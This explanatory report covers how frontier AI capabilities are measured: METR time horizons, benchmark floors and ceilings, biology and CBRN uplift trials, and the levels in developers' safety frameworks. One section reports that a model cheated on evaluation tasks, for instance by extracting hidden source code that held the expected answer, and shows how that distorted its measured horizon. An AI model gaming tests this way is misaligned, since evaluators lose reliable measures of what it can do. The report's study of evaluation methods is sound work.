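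An agent's results on different milestones may also be correlated because they share a cause. Suppose an agent finds the right approach in 1 out of 20 attempts at a task, and then passes both milestones, but otherwise passes neither. If each milestone were tested separately from a fresh start, the agent would pass each one 5% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives an estimated completion rate of 1 in 400, but the actual rate is 1 in 20. More attempts from the same prepared starting points would measure the 5% rates more precisely but wouldn't reveal the correlation. To detect it, a tester would need runs in which the agent reaches the second milestone by itself, and a weak agent rarely produces such runs.

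## Scales that run out: floors, ceilings and time horizons

Counting steps can separate agents that never finish a task, but every score still has a limited range. Systems below the floor all get the same score, as do systems above the ceiling, so capability can change a great deal in either region without changing the score.

AI models now improve fast enough to cross the whole range of a test in little more than a year. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reports that the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems when the test launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 98% and calls the test saturated, meaning the best models have reached its ceiling. The model then solved the last problem no AI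 had solved, and Epoch also declared the tier saturated.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected set of 43 problems, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The rise is far too large for the corrections to explain much of it. However, the test ranked models poorly near the bottom and top of its scale. At launch, a score of 5% meant solving two or three problems. By September 2026, even a far better successor to GPT-6 Astra could have scored only 2.4 points higher.

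### Progress below the floor

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a practice network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. No model completed the attack before April 2026, so a pass/fail score would have given every earlier model a zero. But those models differed in the average number of steps they completed.

A simple calculation shows how much a pass/fail score can hide on such a long task. Suppose an agent has the same chance of completing each step, and a run ends at the first failure:

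| Average steps completed | Chance of finishing all 32 | Chance that ten runs include no finish |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1 in 430,000 | almost 100% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 97% |
| 10 | 6% | 56% |

If a tester ran each of these three agents ten times, it is more likely than not that none of the thirty runs would complete the attack. All three agents would then score zero, although the third is about 24,000 times more likely to finish than the first. Real steps differ in difficulty, so a tester can't use this method to convert an average step count into a chance of finishing.

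### How METR builds a time horizon

A step count is meaningful only for the practice network where it was taken. Percentage scores have the same weakness, because 60% on an easy benchmark may require less ability than 10% on a hard one. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a scale, the time horizon, that would cover many levels of difficulty. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

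The METR researchers first timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who made more than 800 attempts at tasks that took between one second and 30 hours. For example, picking out the one shell script from four file names takes about three seconds, while making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes about eight hours. The researchers defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to very slow attempts. When they had no usable times, they estimated the length.

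Each AI agent then made about eight attempts at each task. The researchers recorded every attempt as a pass or a failure, including on tasks with graded scores, where they set the pass mark at the level of human performance. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results:

success probability = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are the values that fit the agent's results best. When t equals h, the success probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve:

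80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If β is 1 and the 50% horizon is one hour, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. In the 2025 results, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

The time-horizon method uses the logistic curve from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Because difficulty is based on human times and each agent has its own curve, adding a new system doesn't change the values for old ones, although it can in ordinary item response theory.

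The scale can compare models released years apart because it covers tasks from seconds to hours. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds. The o3 model, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, had one of about 12 hours. If β were 1 for all three, they would get these percentage scores on tasks of a single length:

| Model | Two-second tasks | One-hour tasks | Twelve-hour tasks |
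|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50% | 0.06% | under 0.01% |
| o3 | 99.97% | 65% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | over 99.99% | 92% | 50% |

A benchmark of two-second tasks could not separate o3 from Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-2 would score zero on one of twelve-hour tasks, so no single task length measures all three models well. The time horizon avoids this problem by measuring each model mainly on tasks near its own limit and comparing the results by how long the tasks take humans.

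Kwa and colleagues had to write 66 extra tasks at the bottom of the scale, each 30 seconds or less, to measure models from before 2023. In a note on the method's limits, a METR researcher calls these tasks lower in quality than some existing easy benchmarks, but says the uncertainty would be extremely wide without them (METR, 2026). An error at this end of the scale matters little for the long-run trend, because whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, later models improved on it by a factor of thousands.

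### What the human times mean

A 12-hour horizon describes only how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take people. Agents usually finish much faster. An agent with this horizon may also have much better or worse than even odds on a particular 12-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

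The reading also depends on whom the testers timed. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as its maintainers did. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A task that takes a newcomer 12 hours might therefore take someone who knows the project between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. The comparison covered only a few tasks, but it shows that "hours of human work" is not a fixed unit.

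METR's averages leave out failed human attempts, although only 286 of 558 attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. When a person gives up after six hours, that suggests the task takes longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't affect their growth rate.

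Equal multiples of human time also don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between two and 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time horizon is highly sensitive between two and 30 minutes, where a modest gain in capability can look like a large one.

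### The ceiling in METR's readings

METR's first set of tasks soon became too easy. In January 2026, METR released a larger version, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

The extra tasks made the time-horizon estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Changing the tasks also changes the estimates for models already measured, which adding a new model doesn't do. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

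The improvement in precision did not last, because the next models were stronger:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | up to about 60 hours |
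| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first four rows are from January 2026, before a correction that lowered the readings of recent models by up to 20%. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. When METR published the Mythos reading in May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

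The interval for Claude Mythos Preview includes the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, and this result doesn't show that the two are equally capable. But a developer with a threshold of, say, 40 hours could not have used it to rule out that Claude Mythos Preview had crossed that threshold.

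Horizon estimates become less certain near the ceiling because few tasks remain there and the curve of success against task length is shallow. METR's figures put Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 70 minutes. The curve through that point and the 12-hour 50% horizon predicts 56% success on eight-hour tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks, so a nearly fourfold increase in length lowers success by only 19 points. Average success on the 31 longest tasks has a standard error of up to nine points from the choice of tasks. On this curve, a nine-point error changes the horizon by a factor of about 1.8.

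The choice of curve also matters more here. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early case, completed nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but none lasting two to four. Its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because the failures on the longer tasks lowered the whole curve.

METR (2026) examined such effects in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, published in March. METR had just corrected a mistake in its calculation. A penalty intended to prevent extreme results had made every curve too shallow, which raised the strongest models' 50% horizons. METR then counted every Claude Opus 4.6 attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and with so few long tasks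 to constrain it, the flatter curve reached 50% at a longer task length.

A few tasks can have a similar effect. When the published tasks, about 15% of METR's total, are excluded, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from four machine-learning tasks on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the published tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised these. The model may be unusually good at this kind of work, which would make the higher figure correct for these tasks but a poor guide to its performance on others.

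Errors in the human times also push up the highest horizon estimates. If testers measure many tasks imprecisely, the tasks that appear longest will tend to be ones whose times they overestimated. METR calculated that correcting for this might lower the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but could not exclude a much smaller or larger effect. Most of the reasonable alternatives it tried gave a lower horizon, and the results generally stayed within the published intervals. The choice of tasks still created more uncertainty than the choice of formula.

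### When cheating determines the reading

By June 2026 the result could depend on how testers treated a few suspicious attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR (2026) had evaluated with its standard agent software. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated its 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
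|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the question is whether the model did the task as set. But a model that cheated might have succeeded honestly, so this rule can understate capability. Counting cheating as success can overstate it, because finding an answer somewhere the model shouldn't look may be much easier than working it out. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that provided most of the information about such a strong model. The choice among these rules would have mattered less on a test with hundreds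 of long tasks.

METR still judged that the model was not far beyond others of its time, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

### Faulty tasks and the real ceiling

A test's ceiling can be well below 100%. If 10% of the tasks have a wrong answer key, or a grading program that rejects correct solutions, a perfect system that works honestly will score only 90%. These faults also reduce sensitivity, because a system that can solve half the tasks will score 45%, and improving to solve all of them will raise its score by 45 points instead of 50. When scores approach 90%, testers may mistake the remaining gap for a sign that models still lack some ability.

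In an audit released in February 2026, OpenAI found this problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real software projects. Its builders had already filtered the tasks to make sure they were clear and a program could check the solutions. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved every task correctly might score only 84%.

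A model can beat that limit if it happens to write its solution in the form the faulty test requires, or if it has memorized the expected solution. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a higher score above the limit may reflect more memorization instead of better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

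METR has also had to fix its own tasks. When it enlarged its collection in January 2026, it removed 15 and changed 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors, or an agent could easily cheat.

Faulty tasks most affect measurements of very high reliability. METR explains in its January note that if 2% of tasks are broken, even a perfect model will appear to succeed only 98% of the time. The model's estimated 99% horizon will be zero, because it never reaches 99% on tasks of any length. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

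### Raising the ceiling

Adding longer tasks would raise a low ceiling, but these are expensive. Getting two human completion times for each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, compared with 2,529 hours for all the human attempts behind the original METR study. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, the new timings would cost $960,000, not including the cost of building the tasks. The total could be much higher, since about half of the human attempts at METR's longer tasks failed.

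Testing and reviewing the models' runs also takes time, usually at least one to two weeks in total. METR runs each task six times, for a total of more than 1,000 runs. People then review the runs that automatic checks or other reviewers have flagged as possible cheating.

METR nevertheless extended its scale in November 2026 with a new collection that includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on a report by The Information, says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about one working week. The old tasks only went up to 30 hours, so the previous scale could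 not have measured this directly. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal gives, it will grow tenfold in a year, which is how long a new set of long tasks might take to build.

A high reading on this scale doesn't mean that models can do a week of any kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded unaided on 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. On these tasks, the 50% horizon would be less than about four hours, roughly a tenth of the week estimated from METR's tasks. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI estimated task lengths and success rates from its everyday work, and the agents may have used different models. But the difference is large, and it fits METR's earlier finding that horizons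 vary greatly between kinds of work. For example, horizons for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and models performed close to the floor on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes one task in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. If a design must be useful to pass, every model scores zero. A graded score would help only if the staff could agree on what makes one of these designs better than another.

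## Human uplift trials and their endpoints

Many capability thresholds concern what people can do with a model's help, so uplift trials test the person and the model together. A beginner may not know what to ask the model, or may not notice when it is wrong.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people like those the threshold describes and randomly assign them to a treatment group or a control group. Both groups get ordinary tools, usually web search, and the treatment group also gets the AI system. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a difference in their results too large to be chance is probably due to the AI.

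Before a trial, researchers choose a primary endpoint, the main outcome they will use to judge the trial. They often register this choice publicly so that they can't measure twenty outcomes and report whichever came out best. The endpoint largely determines what the trial can detect. If it is pass/fail and almost nobody passes, the result of a 150-person trial may depend on about ten successes.

The control group also has to stay free of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that search engines now include AI-generated answers and that participants may use a chatbot at home. Either would help the control group and hide some of the uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that a developer may update the model halfway through the trial. It advises researchers to fix the model version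 and to report the size of an effect with its uncertainty, not just whether it is statistically significant.

Very small trials can detect only very large effects. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory a three-day task with harmless bacteria. Three of the five with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour about a quarter of the time. With groups of five, the gap must be at least four people to be significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers conclude that such studies should describe where people get stuck instead of testing hypotheses. That makes sense for a pilot, but such a description can't show whether uplift is below a threshold.

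Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend tasks that few or none of the control group can complete, since AI can't add much if most people succeed without it. However, if a task is so hard that most people fail even with AI, both groups will score close to zero.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, run by the non-profit Active Site. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The treatment group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The control group of 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

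Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from. The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that someone who fails any one of these tasks could not build a virus from scratch.

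| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks (primary endpoint) | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it reached the primary endpoint. None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. The closest was in growing cells, where chance alone would produce a gap in favour of AI at least as large as the one observed about 6% of the time.

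### What the primary endpoint could detect

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI reducing the success rate by about three quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI.

The researchers had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks turned out to be much harder. With five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13, or 17%, for a statistically significant result.

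If the true success rate without AI was 6.6%, the chance of a significant result depended on the true effect of AI roughly as follows:

| Success rate with AI | Increase over the control group | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.4 times | about 10% |
| 13% | 2 times | about 30% |
| 20% | 3 times | about 70% |
| 26% | 4 times | about 95% |

These figures are for Fisher's exact test, which Hong and colleagues used on the primary endpoint. Their own estimates are slightly higher, with a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By either calculation, the trial would probably have missed a doubling. For an 80% chance of detection, the true success rate with AI would have needed to be about 21%, more than three times the control group's. The trial would have needed about 280 people per group to detect a doubling that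 reliably, and about 1,400 per group to detect a 1.4-fold increase.

The trial was still informative, because many people had expected a large effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the result. Their median predictions were 12% without AI and 27% with it. If those had been the true rates, the trial would have had about a 70% chance of finding a significant difference. The result is good evidence against a severalfold increase in the success rate, but not against a modest increase.

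### Analyses chosen after the results

Hong and colleagues combined the pass/fail results from all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helped at all. For the three core tasks together, they estimated that AI made success 1.32 times as likely (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

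The researchers decided to pool the tasks after seeing the low completion rates, which is a fair objection to this analysis. They fitted four versions of the model and selected one by how well it predicted data left out of the fit, a rule that does not favour a positive result. The other three gave similar overall estimates. The choice of model therefore probably did not create the apparent effect, but this does not answer the objection to pooling, and the interval also includes the possibility of no effect.

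The estimate for a "typical" task also comes from only five tasks, which were not independent. For instance, participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt to produce the virus, so help with the cells could improve both results. The uplift on a project made up of several tasks could exceed 2.62, the upper limit for one task. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would be nearly three times as likely.

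A graded analysis also favored the AI group. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 steps, and the estimated probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks. The results for the 21 steps are not independent, because the same people appear in all of them and nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones. The researchers had also preregistered one intermediate milestone per task, and the AI group did better on all of these except virus production. Because the milestones came late in each task, they provided little information about people who got stuck early.

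One result did meet the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the control group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would occur about 2.5% of the time. But the researchers tested four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, and a common adjustment would have lowered the significance threshold to 1.25%. Excluding people who dropped out can also undo the balance created by random assignment.

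After the laboratory work, Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original value, because the supplies they had provided made the original mark too hard to reach. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before learning which participants were in which group, so they could not have chosen the changes to favour either group.

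The trial may also have had an elicitation gap on the human side, which would affect every analysis of it. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. More practised users might have benefited more.

### OpenAI's study of early 2024

An earlier trial used a graded endpoint from the start. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had the model and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Participants answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat and did no laboratory work. Graders rated the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which came from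 people with the model. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

The model raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. OpenAI then set 8 out of 10 as its cut-off for concern. On almost every question, more people reached that score with the model than without it. OpenAI found none of these differences statistically significant and described the uplift as "at most" mild.

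That conclusion depended partly on how OpenAI corrected for running many tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which limits the overall chance of a false positive. Five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant make 50 comparisons, so correcting for all of them would reduce the level to 0.1%. With 25 people per group, the difference needed for an 80% chance of detection would rise from about 0.7 to 1.2 standard deviations. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, the difference would have been significant.

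Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that critics objected mainly to this correction. One of them, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the study had one obvious question, whether the model makes answers more accurate, and that testing it once required no correction. He also objected that 25 people per group were too few, that failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none, and that the 8-out-of-10 cut-off discarded information.

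Marcus was right that the study could not support much reassurance. OpenAI itself wrote that the study could detect only very large effects, and that in this kind of test, missing a danger could be far worse than raising a false alarm. Marcus's evidence for a real effect was weaker. On one task, four of 25 experts with the model reached the cut-off, compared with one of 25 without it, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 17% of the time. He also noted that experts with the model did better on all five tasks, which he compared to five coin flips landing the same way. But the same people did all five tasks, so a few unusually able people in one group could have raised that group's scores on all of them. OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by naming total accuracy as its primary endpoint beforehand.

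### The Threshold Exceedance Framework

Researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights tried to set a rule in advance for when uplift is large enough to matter. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) applied the rule to a model that had not yet been released. The study included 527 people and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Participants in the first three areas needed at least one relevant college course but could not have a degree in the subject. The nuclear area had no minimum requirement.

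Participants wrote plans for a fictional scenario, and nobody carried the plans out. Group A wrote a plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second. Groups B and C took part only on the first day, B without AI and C with it. Comparing Group C's plans with the first-day plans from Groups A and B measures "generative" uplift, the help AI gives in writing a plan from scratch. Comparing Group A's revised plans with its original ones measures "revisionist" uplift, the help AI gives in improving a plan.

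At least two technical experts and two specialists in the methods of violent groups graded each plan, without knowing whether its writer had used AI. They rated qualities such as accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales, and estimated the chance of success as a percentage. If two ratings differed by at least three points on a scale, or 30 percentage points on an estimate, another expert also graded the plan. The researchers averaged all the ratings.

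The main criterion counts as exceeded if at least one measure meets these conditions in both comparisons:

- The improvement with AI is statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction.
- The improvement is at least 10% of the measure's range, which is one point on an 11-point scale or 10 percentage points on an estimated chance.

Under the framework, the overall threshold is breached only if the results meet three further criteria. Experts must rate at least 10% of the sampled work with AI as expert-level instruction, and more than 70% of the plans must have drawn on technical instructions from the model. The estimated chances of success must also exceed levels based on past attacks. Only the radiological area met every criterion. Amazon then gave the model further safety training and updated its content filters, and reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds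 in a repeat test.

Two of these criteria did little to separate the four areas. The share of expert-level work ranged from 19% to 69%, above the 10% cut-off in every case, and the share with technical instructions was at least 96% in all four. The decision therefore depended on the main criterion and the estimated chances of success.

The main criterion makes false alarms rare but increases the risk of missing real uplift. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting an effect, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. A model that helped people write plans from scratch but did not help them revise would not breach the threshold, however large the first effect was. The 10-point minimum can also exclude large relative changes. For example, an increase in the estimated chance of success from 1% to 10% would fall short because it is only 9 points. On a scale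 from 1 to 10, the minimum would be 0.9 points, so the 0.88-point gain among OpenAI's experts would narrowly miss it.

In the revisionist comparison, no group spent a second day revising without AI, so some of the improvement may come from having more time. Requiring generative uplift as well protects against a false alarm caused by the extra time, but it doesn't separate the effect of AI on revision from the effect of that time.

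With about 45 people in each group, the study could reliably detect a generative effect of about half a standard deviation before the correction, and only larger effects after it. A result below the threshold in biology therefore does not rule out a smaller benefit. Gupta and colleagues fixed in advance how much evidence would establish a breach, but set no matching standard for showing that a model is safely below the threshold.

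### Trials and the pace of model releases

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial, writes in an article for METR (2026) that the trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new leading models appeared during the eight weeks of laboratory work alone.

The researchers gave participants GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. Introducing these models during the trial kept it closer to what the public could use, but also means the result does not describe any one model. The researchers published in February 2026, six months after the laboratory work ended and the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

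Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to check the faster benchmarks that developers run on every model. He says that once researchers have recruited participants, giving them another model costs little. That is true if everyone in the treatment group can use all the models, as in the Active Site trial. Comparing the models with one another would require a separate group for each, and splitting the same number of participants among more groups would make every comparison less precise.

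Even with two trials a year, developers would release models that no trial had tested. Righetti accepts this if a developer can tighten the safeguards later and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. Tightening safeguards later would not work for a model whose weights are already public.

A repeat of the trial with the same endpoint and size might not settle much. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If the control group stayed at 6.6%, a trial with about 76 people per group would usually fail to detect even an increase to 11%. Researchers could recruit more people, allow more time, or use progress through the steps as the primary endpoint from the start. Using progress as the endpoint would let them detect smaller effects, but they would still have to show how it relates to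 finishing the work.

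## Why safety policies use a few coarse levels

Tests and trials produce success rates, time horizons and uplift estimates, each with a margin of error. Safety policies sort models into only a few levels. OpenAI uses two for each danger, and Microsoft uses four. A developer's obligations change only when a model moves from one level to the next.

### The wording of the levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model reaches the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm much more dangerous, and the Critical level if it could create an unprecedented one. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and even during development for a Critical model. An earlier version of the framework also had a medium level, which o1-preview reached. OpenAI says it streamlined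 the levels to two, each with specific commitments.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which its system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. The table summarises them from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the other companies' levels from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*:

| Level | Who gets help | What the model helps them do |
|---|---|---|
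| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert | Develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded team without a world-leading specialist | Design and use a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 |
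| Microsoft, Medium | An expert with a PhD | Develop a known threat |
| Microsoft, High | An expert, or someone with a science education | Develop a new threat (expert) or a known one (science education) |
| Microsoft, Critical | An expert, or someone with little skill | Develop a highly dangerous new threat (expert) or a known one (little skill) |

A model also reaches OpenAI's Critical level if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can produce a regulated or new biological threat without human help.

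None of these descriptions includes a test score. The numbers in the footnotes to CB-2 describe the scenario, which involves a team with millions of dollars and a skill that perhaps a few hundred people have. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 version, points out that the framework gives no details of OpenAI's capability tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that a Critical model in cybersecurity can find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems", but gives no figure for "many". xAI and Magic rely more heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Microsoft argues that verbal levels leave room to adapt while the understanding of these risks is still developing.

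Levels with similar descriptions can also differ in what they require. OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern people with basic training, but OpenAI measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic names no baseline for CB-1. OpenAI's level requires only that the person can create the threat, while Anthropic's also requires that they can use it. A model could therefore reach one level but not the other.

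*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe", with no measurable condition.

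The researchers favour pairing a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for safeguards. For example, a developer might promise that if beginners complete 20% of a set of practice tasks with a model's help, its filters will block at least 99% of harmful requests. A low score on these criteria doesn't prove that a company is careless, because the assessment covers what developers have written down, and what they do may be better or worse.

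### The case for a few fixed levels

A developer that sets a level in advance makes its promise before it knows which model will reach the level or how much a delay will cost. Once a model is ready to sell, everyone involved has a reason to read the evidence generously. Anthropic says its early levels led it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, because it needed to meet its own standard. It put the filters into use in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but it did make the promise before it built the filters.

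Fixed levels also make it easier to check whether a developer has kept its promises. An auditor has to establish only whether a model had reached the level and whether the required safeguards were working, whereas a developer could dispute a vague promise indefinitely. This matters more now that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation.

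A published level also makes it obvious when a company lowers its standards. A company that has promised to act at 20% has to either act at that level or publish a different number. If a policy says only that the company will weigh the risks, the company can accept a little more risk with each release without changing the text.

Finally, the evidence may support only a few levels. By the standard used earlier for comparing two agents, a test of 20 tasks can reliably distinguish only about three success rates, such as 5%, 38% and 80%. A test of 100 tasks can distinguish about seven. A policy with fifty levels would imply more precision than any current test of realistic attacks has.

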